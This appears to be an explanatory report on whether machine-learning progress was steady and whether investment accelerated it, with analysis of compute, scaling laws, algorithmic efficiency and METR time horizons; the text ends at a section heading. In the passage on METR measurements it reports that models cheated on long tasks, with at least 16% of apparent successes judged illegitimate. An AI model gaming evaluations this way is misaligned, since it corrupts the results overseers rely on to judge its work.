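# Steady Progress, Thresholds of Usefulness and Investment Surges in Machine Learning

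## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's systems, had become a neglected area of research by 2008, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that by early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

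People in the industry often explain this growth with one story. Performance improved steadily for about a decade, the systems became good and cheap enough to use, and their usefulness then attracted money and talent that made progress even faster. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told it in one sentence in a 2024 blog post that Lockwood excerpts in *The Intelligence Age*: deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) "worked, got predictably better with scale", and people devoted more and more resources to it. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, went further in January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the swings in public mood there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". He granted that the trend might not continue but credited it with a "decade-long track record", which Axios' *Behind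 the Curtain* (2026) quoted on the day the essay came out. Both men run companies that use this story to raise money, so it deserves checking.

It consists of four claims:

1. Measured performance rose steadily for about a decade. This is false if the record is mostly plateaus and leaps, or if the pace itself changed along the way.
2. Usefulness arrived late and quickly. This is false if people found the systems more and more worth using all along, in step with the test scores.
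3. Usefulness drew the money. This is false if investors came earlier, on the expectation of usefulness, or came for some other reason.
4. The money sped up progress. This is false if the extra spending only kept progress going at its old pace.

Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the order of events. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, explains it in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* with the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 meters per second. Gun makers whose bullets reach only 100 meters per second would foresee this gain and spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to achieve it. The buyer would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, with no great jump in value for money. AI Impacts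 does not know how well history supports this argument. If it holds for AI, investment should rise before usefulness does.

### Training, benchmarks and compute

A neural network is made up of units, called neurons, that each take in numbers, compute a weighted average and pass on a result. The weights start out random. To train a network to recognize handwritten digits, a programmer feeds in a picture of, say, a 2, and the network outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to raise the probability of "2" and lower the others. It works backward from the last layer of neurons to the first, because the effect of a weight in the middle depends on everything after it. After millions or billions of such examples, the network is accurate.

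This process is called training, and running the finished network is called inference. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They use reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

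Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. Researchers track training compute closely because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of compute, data or model size.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. Because the problems stay the same, scores from different years can be compared, at least until models reach the top of the scale or the test questions leak into the training data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but is not one now.

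AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Google released TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks, in 2015. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026.

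The decade in question differs between accounts. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022), a retrospective by the then head of Google's research division, covers 2011 to 2021 and so ends before ChatGPT's release. Amodei's decade runs up to 2026. Progress could have been steady in one of these periods but not the other.

### Capability, usefulness and value

Capability is what a system can do on a test. Usefulness is whether the system is worth using for a real task. The usefulness threshold is the level of reliability and cost at which using it beats the alternative. Economic value is what people pay for the system or gain from it. People arguing about AI progress often switch between capability, usefulness and economic value, even though the three can differ widely.

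Programming is the best-measured case. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model is scored on whether its code passes automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some did not fix the problem.

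The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and each model got one attempt, without the rounds of feedback a human programmer would normally get. METR therefore presents the result as a caution about interpreting benchmark scores, not as a limit on what the models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evaluation gap".

Value also needs to be divided into what people pay and what they gain, because the first is a poor guide to the second. Economists call the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price the consumer surplus. *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated Americans' surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in about $7 billion from it in the United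 States that year. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, so revenue leaves out most of the benefit.

Surplus estimates of this kind rest on how much money people would accept to go without AI for a month. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of $98 in July 2025 but a median of only $3.40. Half of users valued the tools at $3.40 or less, and a minority who valued them highly raised the mean. Multiplying the mean by 98 million users and twelve months gives roughly the published total of $116 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page of the same name, which updates the estimate, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. Between March and July 2026, the total rose only because there were more users, while the average user's valuation fell slightly, so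 a rising total is not by itself evidence that the systems got better.

### Constant growth on two kinds of chart

Most measures of AI inputs, and some measures of performance, grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. This growth appears as a steepening curve on an ordinary scale, where equal distances represent equal amounts, and as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 is therefore as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024.

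If a quantity x grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it equals x(0) · (1 + g)^t. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: log x(t) = log x(0) + t · log(1 + g). Plotted against t, this is a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every year, the table gives its height on two charts, each ten centimeters tall.

| Year | Value | Gain during the year | Height on an ordinary chart (cm) | Height on a logarithmic chart (cm) |
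|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 0.63 | 6 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 1.25 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | 2.50 | 8 |
| 9 | 512 | 256 | 5.00 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 10.00 | 10 |

On the ordinary chart, the curve is less than seven millimeters high after six years, then climbs more than nine centimeters in the next four. A viewer could easily mistake this for a quiet decade followed by a sudden arrival and a speed-up, although the growth rate never changed. Showing that money made progress faster requires finding a bend in the line on the logarithmic chart.

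Logarithmic charts also help compare performance on tests with performance in real work. One common measure of AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that it doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models face a "messiness tax" outside the laboratory, which may simply multiply their time horizon by a constant below one. This would lower the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. If the constant were a quarter, real-world performance would trail test performance by two doublings, or about fourteen months, but would improve at the same rate.

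It is still unclear whether the tax is constant. METR found that maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, so the gap may be widening. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field when they were released.

### What "steady" can mean

"Steady" can mean that a measure gains the same amount each year, that it gains the same percentage each year, or that it never makes a large jump. A single series can pass one of these tests and fail another.

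Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises over four years from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90%. Measured in points, progress is steady, at ten points a year. Measured as a percentage of the previous score, progress is slowing, because the yearly gain shrinks from 20% to 12.5%. Measured by the error rate, progress is accelerating, because errors fall by a fifth in the first year and by half in the last. Which description is right depends on what a user cares about, and the error rate probably matters most to someone who has to check every answer.

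The distinction matters in Altman's version of the story. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of capability, so spending that grows by a constant percentage each year raises capability by a constant amount each year. A surge of investment could then keep progress steady without speeding it up. Altman expects the spending to continue because he thinks the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, though the post offers no data for this.

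Testing the claim that large jumps are absent requires a way to measure the size of a jump. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for instance, made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare in any technology. The measurement depends on how the analyst extends the earlier trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgment. In the doubling table, the final year's gain of 512 is exactly one year of progress for an analyst who expects doubling. An analyst who draws a straight line from the starting value to the value in year nine gets an average gain of about 57 a year, and so counts the same gain as nine years of progress.

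Averages can also hide jumps. A series that runs 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 64 doubles yearly on average, but all its growth comes in two jumps. Lockwood raises a similar objection to Amodei's essay, arguing that scaling laws are jagged up close and smooth only from far away, and that calling them smooth reinterprets them much as people reinterpreted Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) so that it would still hold. The worry is fair, because no evidence could count against a trend if its defenders may choose a new measure whenever the old one stops fitting.

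### Why warning matters

Much of the argument over steadiness comes from people who forecast the arrival of very powerful AI and want to know whether anyone will have time to react. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* distinguishes among a jump away from the earlier curve, a curve that is merely steep, and progress that takes little calendar time. Progress can follow its old trend exactly and still move too fast for a legislature to keep up. As *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* puts it, "continuous doesn't necessarily mean slow". In the usual view, as *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* describes it, continuity means that slightly less rapid change comes before the rapid change.

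CeSIA, a French AI safety center, argues that this kind of predictability gives more warning of new capabilities and makes it easier to put regulation in place in time. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a slow transition should put more effort into building the capacity to steer governments and companies, and less into getting every technical detail right in advance. A sudden transition would reverse those priorities and make it more likely that a single company or state got far ahead of the rest.

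However, if progress is slow and continuous enough, people may get used to each change and miss the point at which they should have acted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two researchers in the debate over takeoff speeds, raises the harder problem that progress may look smooth only in retrospect, once everybody knows which measure to plot. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have drawn a good trend line through image-recognition scores and learned very little from it about when a chatbot would be worth paying for.

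## What went into machine learning from 2010: computing power, algorithms and money

A developer with the same budget as last year can train a better model this year, because chips do more for each dollar and researchers have found training methods that need less computing. A developer with a bigger budget can do better still. Effective compute combines these gains in one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and training compute is itself the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys:

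effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates add. If g is the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, then g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(computing power per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency).

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates the growth of each factor. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. The latest figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The researcher Anson Ho's best guess there is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

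| Factor | Growth in one year | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 0.544 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 0.173 |
| Training compute (the two above multiplied) | 5.2× | 0.717 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1.000 (0.301 to 1.699) |
| Effective compute | 52× (10× to 260×) | 1.717 (1.018 to 2.416) |

Suppose a company spent $100 million on a training run last year. On these trends, it spends $350 million this year and gets 5.2 times as many operations. If its algorithms are also ten times as efficient, the new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods on 52 times the compute. The very wide range for effective compute comes almost entirely from uncertainty about algorithms. With the older estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the multiple would be about 16.

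### How fast training compute grew

Training compute is much easier to track. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated it in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* for 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 18 to 21 months (the paper's figures vary). This is close to Moore's law, so better chips can account for most of the growth. From 2010 to early 2022, it doubled about every six months. Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, but the plausible ranges for the doubling time, 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months after, are too far apart for the change to be noise.

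Sevilla and colleagues also found a group of much larger models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute doubled only about every ten months. They were not confident that these models form a separate group. Earlier analysts, who had fewer systems and fitted a single trend to them, reached very different estimates, from a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 to one every two years or more between 2018 and 2020.

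Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates. For all notable models since 2010, steady growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year fitted about as well as any curve with a bend in it. A bend fitted better for models that were among the ten largest when released, whose growth was considerably faster until around 2018 and then slowed to about 4 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments used less computing power than existing hardware could provide, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

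The newest figures are similar. *Trends in AI* gives growth in training compute for frontier language models of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about 5 times a year. Training compute therefore grew about as fast after ChatGPT's release as before it. But this rate may not describe the most recent models as well, since Ho remarked in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

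### What a training run costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) worked out what 41 models cost to train. They counted only energy and the value the hardware lost during each run, because chips remain useful afterwards. On this basis, the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 cost $40 million by this measure, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. They projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

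Costs have since risen faster than that trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, the figure would have been about $300 million by then. Companies' total spending on computing has grown even faster than the cost of single training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

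Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-3 shows how much of the growth in compute came from money. Costs are in 2023 dollars.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |
| Cost | $2 million | $500 million | 250 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the increase in compute. The yearly rates in *Trends in AI* imply the same share. Epoch AI gets a similar result by counting hardware instead of dollars. Since 2018, the number of chips in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for about 73% of the growth. These calculations all use Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent,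 but they leave little doubt that most of the extra compute came from higher spending.

The computing power a dollar bought grew by an average of 49% a year, but the growth was uneven. Epoch AI found that it rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

### Why multiplying the input gives regular gains

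In its simplest form, a scaling law for compute reads

error = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. The part that compute can reduce, a · C^(−b), is a power law. If compute grows m times in a year, this part shrinks to m^(−b) of its previous size, wherever it started.

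Suppose b is 0.1 and compute grows fivefold a year. Since 5^(−0.1) is 0.85, the reducible error falls by 15% every year. Regular progress requires compute to keep multiplying, because adding a constant amount each year would reduce the error by a smaller percentage each time. Going from 1 unit to 2 would lower the reducible error by 7%, but going from 10 to 11 would lower it by only 1%.

The exponents are small, so reducing error takes a large increase in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in experiments with transformers (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025), while a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the smaller exponent and about 90 times as much with the larger one.

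Compute itself has to be divided between a larger model and more training data. A more detailed scaling law has a separate term for each:

error = E + B/D^β + G/P^γ

Here D is the amount of data and P is the number of weights in the model. The compute needed is roughly proportional to D · P. If β and γ are about equal, as experiments suggest, it is best to increase data and model size in proportion, so that each grows with the square root of compute. Substituting this into the formula recovers the simple law, with b equal to β/2. Developers did not always follow this policy. OpenAI's influential 2020 scaling study, by Kaplan and colleagues, recommended increasing model size faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a recipe known as Chinchilla, which produced better models with the same compute.

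A scaling law of this kind describes one training method and one kind of data. When researchers find a better method, the curve moves.

### The dispute over algorithms

The best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes it, the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. For image recognition, the halving time was nine months. The method resembles the way economists measure productivity, in that it attributes to algorithms the improvement that extra compute cannot explain.

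Other estimates fall above and below this one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price users pay for a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes their estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 60 a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracked the least compute that any model had needed to match a given capability level.

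There are good reasons to distrust all of these numbers. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so each trend line is based on a handful of models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. The estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the calculation does not separate their effects, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the rate in Ho's 2024 study could be up to nine times too high.

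Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements directly by replacing the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with their older equivalents and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (the leading type of language network before the transformer). Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for the components they did not test still left the total gain under 100 times, whereas Ho's 2024 study implied a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

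Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If an old method using compute C has scaling exponent b₁ and a new one has a larger exponent b₂, the new method can match the old one's error with compute proportional to C^(b₁/b₂). The saving is then proportional to C^(1 − b₁/b₂), which rises with C. In their experiments, the saving from the transformer rose from 7.9 times at a high error level to 29 times at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, the saving is 352 times. Chinchilla contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically, depends on scale.

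This would change the three-factor breakdown, because part of the gain attributed to algorithms would come from spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A exceeds T, capability is T². The usual method divides capability by T, and the remaining T is counted as rapid algorithmic progress even though only compute has changed.

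Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

I would not, however, conclude from this that algorithms hardly mattered.

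The largest LSTM in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the exponent would change it greatly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large scale because compute was growing. If budgets had been flat, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

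Better data is another possible source of progress. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained models with every combination of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two. The models were tiny by current standards, and careful data selection may matter less for large ones. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, though Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

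Small-scale experiments show gains of 1.5 to 2 times a year, while comparisons of released models show gains of 3 times a year or far more. Scale, data and reinforcement learning could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in frontier models.

### Computing power and researchers

None of these calculations counts the people who do the research. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include them in a production function, the formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

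Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is research output, such as papers, patents or benchmark performance. K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is everything else that affects productivity. Doubling computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponent 0.2 on American data for 2017 on companies that provide scientific research and development, rather than fitting it to the history of AI. Pay made up about 80% of the value these companies added. The remaining 20% goes to capital, which the model treats as computing power. This share gives the exponent because, in a competitive market with a production function of this form, each input earns a share of income equal to its exponent.

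This explains how output can grow slowly while computing grows quickly. If computing (K) doubles every two years, K^0.2 grows by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, in that time. Over ten years it grows by a factor of 2^(0.2 × 5) = 2, so output doubles. Papers and patents did double about every ten years over the long run. The calculation assumes that A and L stay constant, and growth in the number of researchers (L) would shorten the doubling time.

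Benchmark measures doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that more efficient algorithms help with benchmarks more than with writing papers. They also doubt their assumption that AI's share of all computing stayed constant. As a rough check, they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia sells worldwide and also makes chips for video games, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with a constant share.

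The assumption is even less credible for the years since then. Adjusted for inflation, Epoch AI's chip data add up to about $3.8 billion of spending in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AI's share could have stayed constant only if spending on all other computing had also risen sixteenfold in under three years.

Correcting the assumption brings the model much closer to the benchmarks. A sixfold rise in AI's share over twelve years would shorten the doubling time of output from ten years to about seven. If AI's computing power instead doubled every six months, as training compute did in Sevilla and colleagues' data, output would double every 2.5 years. That growth rate for computing power is probably too high, because the compute used in one record-setting AI model can grow faster than the total available to the field.

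The exponent is also doubtful for today's leading companies. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models. Applying the payroll method to those figures would give computing power an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7. Output would then double every three to four years if computing power doubled every two. The model is better evidence about the field's long history than about the frontier since 2020.

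Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply, do not stand out from the long-term trend. They date these winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. This result fits steady progress, but the test is weak. Their data before 2000 come at ten-year intervals, so a six-year slump could easily fall between two data points. Their inputs also cover computing as a whole, which kept growing while AI funding fell.

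### How much of the steadiness was bought

Douglas and Verstyuk attribute the growth of computing power (K) over most of the period they study almost entirely to falling prices, with investment playing a modest part. Researchers could keep up with the trend on a fairly stable budget, but since 2010 keeping up at the frontier has required growing budgets.

With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year halves the reducible error in a little over four years. A developer with a flat budget, whose compute therefore grows only 1.49-fold a year, would need about 17 years. Better algorithms would help both developers, but would help the one with the growing budget more if Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right.

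Part of the steady progress therefore came from rising spending, and each further increase now costs far more. Multiplying the budget of a $2 million training run by 3.5 adds $5 million, which a research laboratory can find without having a product to sell. The same increase for a $500 million run adds $1.25 billion. The two steps look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second depends on investors or customers willing to pay for it.

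## How fast measured performance has risen, and the speed-up since 2024

Judging what the extra spending bought requires a measure of performance that works over many years, and single benchmarks rarely do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much better. Recent models would all score so high on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, that their results would not show which was better either.

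Two measures avoid this problem. METR's time horizon expresses results in human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Both rose faster after 2024 than in the years before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve:

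log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to METR figures quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A curve through these two points has a β of about 0.46, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by 37%.

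| Length of task (human time) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 48 hours | 28% |

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

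The comparison is with a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon might replace much less than two hours of an experienced employee's time.

### Doubling times since 2019

The table shows how the time horizon has grown. METR measured the first two models on an older version of its tests.

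| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
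| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its first results, version 1.0, in March 2025. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimating the horizons of 14 models. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

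| Period | Version | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.0 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |

Later starting dates give faster growth in both versions, so the change of tasks did not create the speed-up, though it did make the speed-up look larger. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure is the least certain of the five, because it is based on few models and a short period, and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

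The measurements are least reliable for the newest models. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR described the whole suite as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

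Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR rescores such runs when it finds them, but with a rate this high, the longest measured horizons now depend heavily on careful review.

METR has since built a harder set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, much faster than in 2019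 to 2025 but slower than the 17-fold annual growth since 2024 estimated with Time Horizon 1.1. Because the tasks have changed, the lower figure is not good evidence of a slowdown.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Suppose that models A and B have both taken an easy test, and that models B and C have both taken a hard one. Model B's results show how much harder the second test is, and this makes it possible to compare A with C. The ECI extends this reasoning to hundreds of models. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

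score = σ(s · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and s together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 scores 12%, one at 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88% and one at 160 scores 98%. The steps in capability are equal, but the last one raises the score much less than the two before it. This is why raw percentages seem to level off as a benchmark gets easy for the best models, even when the models are improving as fast as ever.

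The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Its main simplification is to summarize each model in a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### The break in 2024

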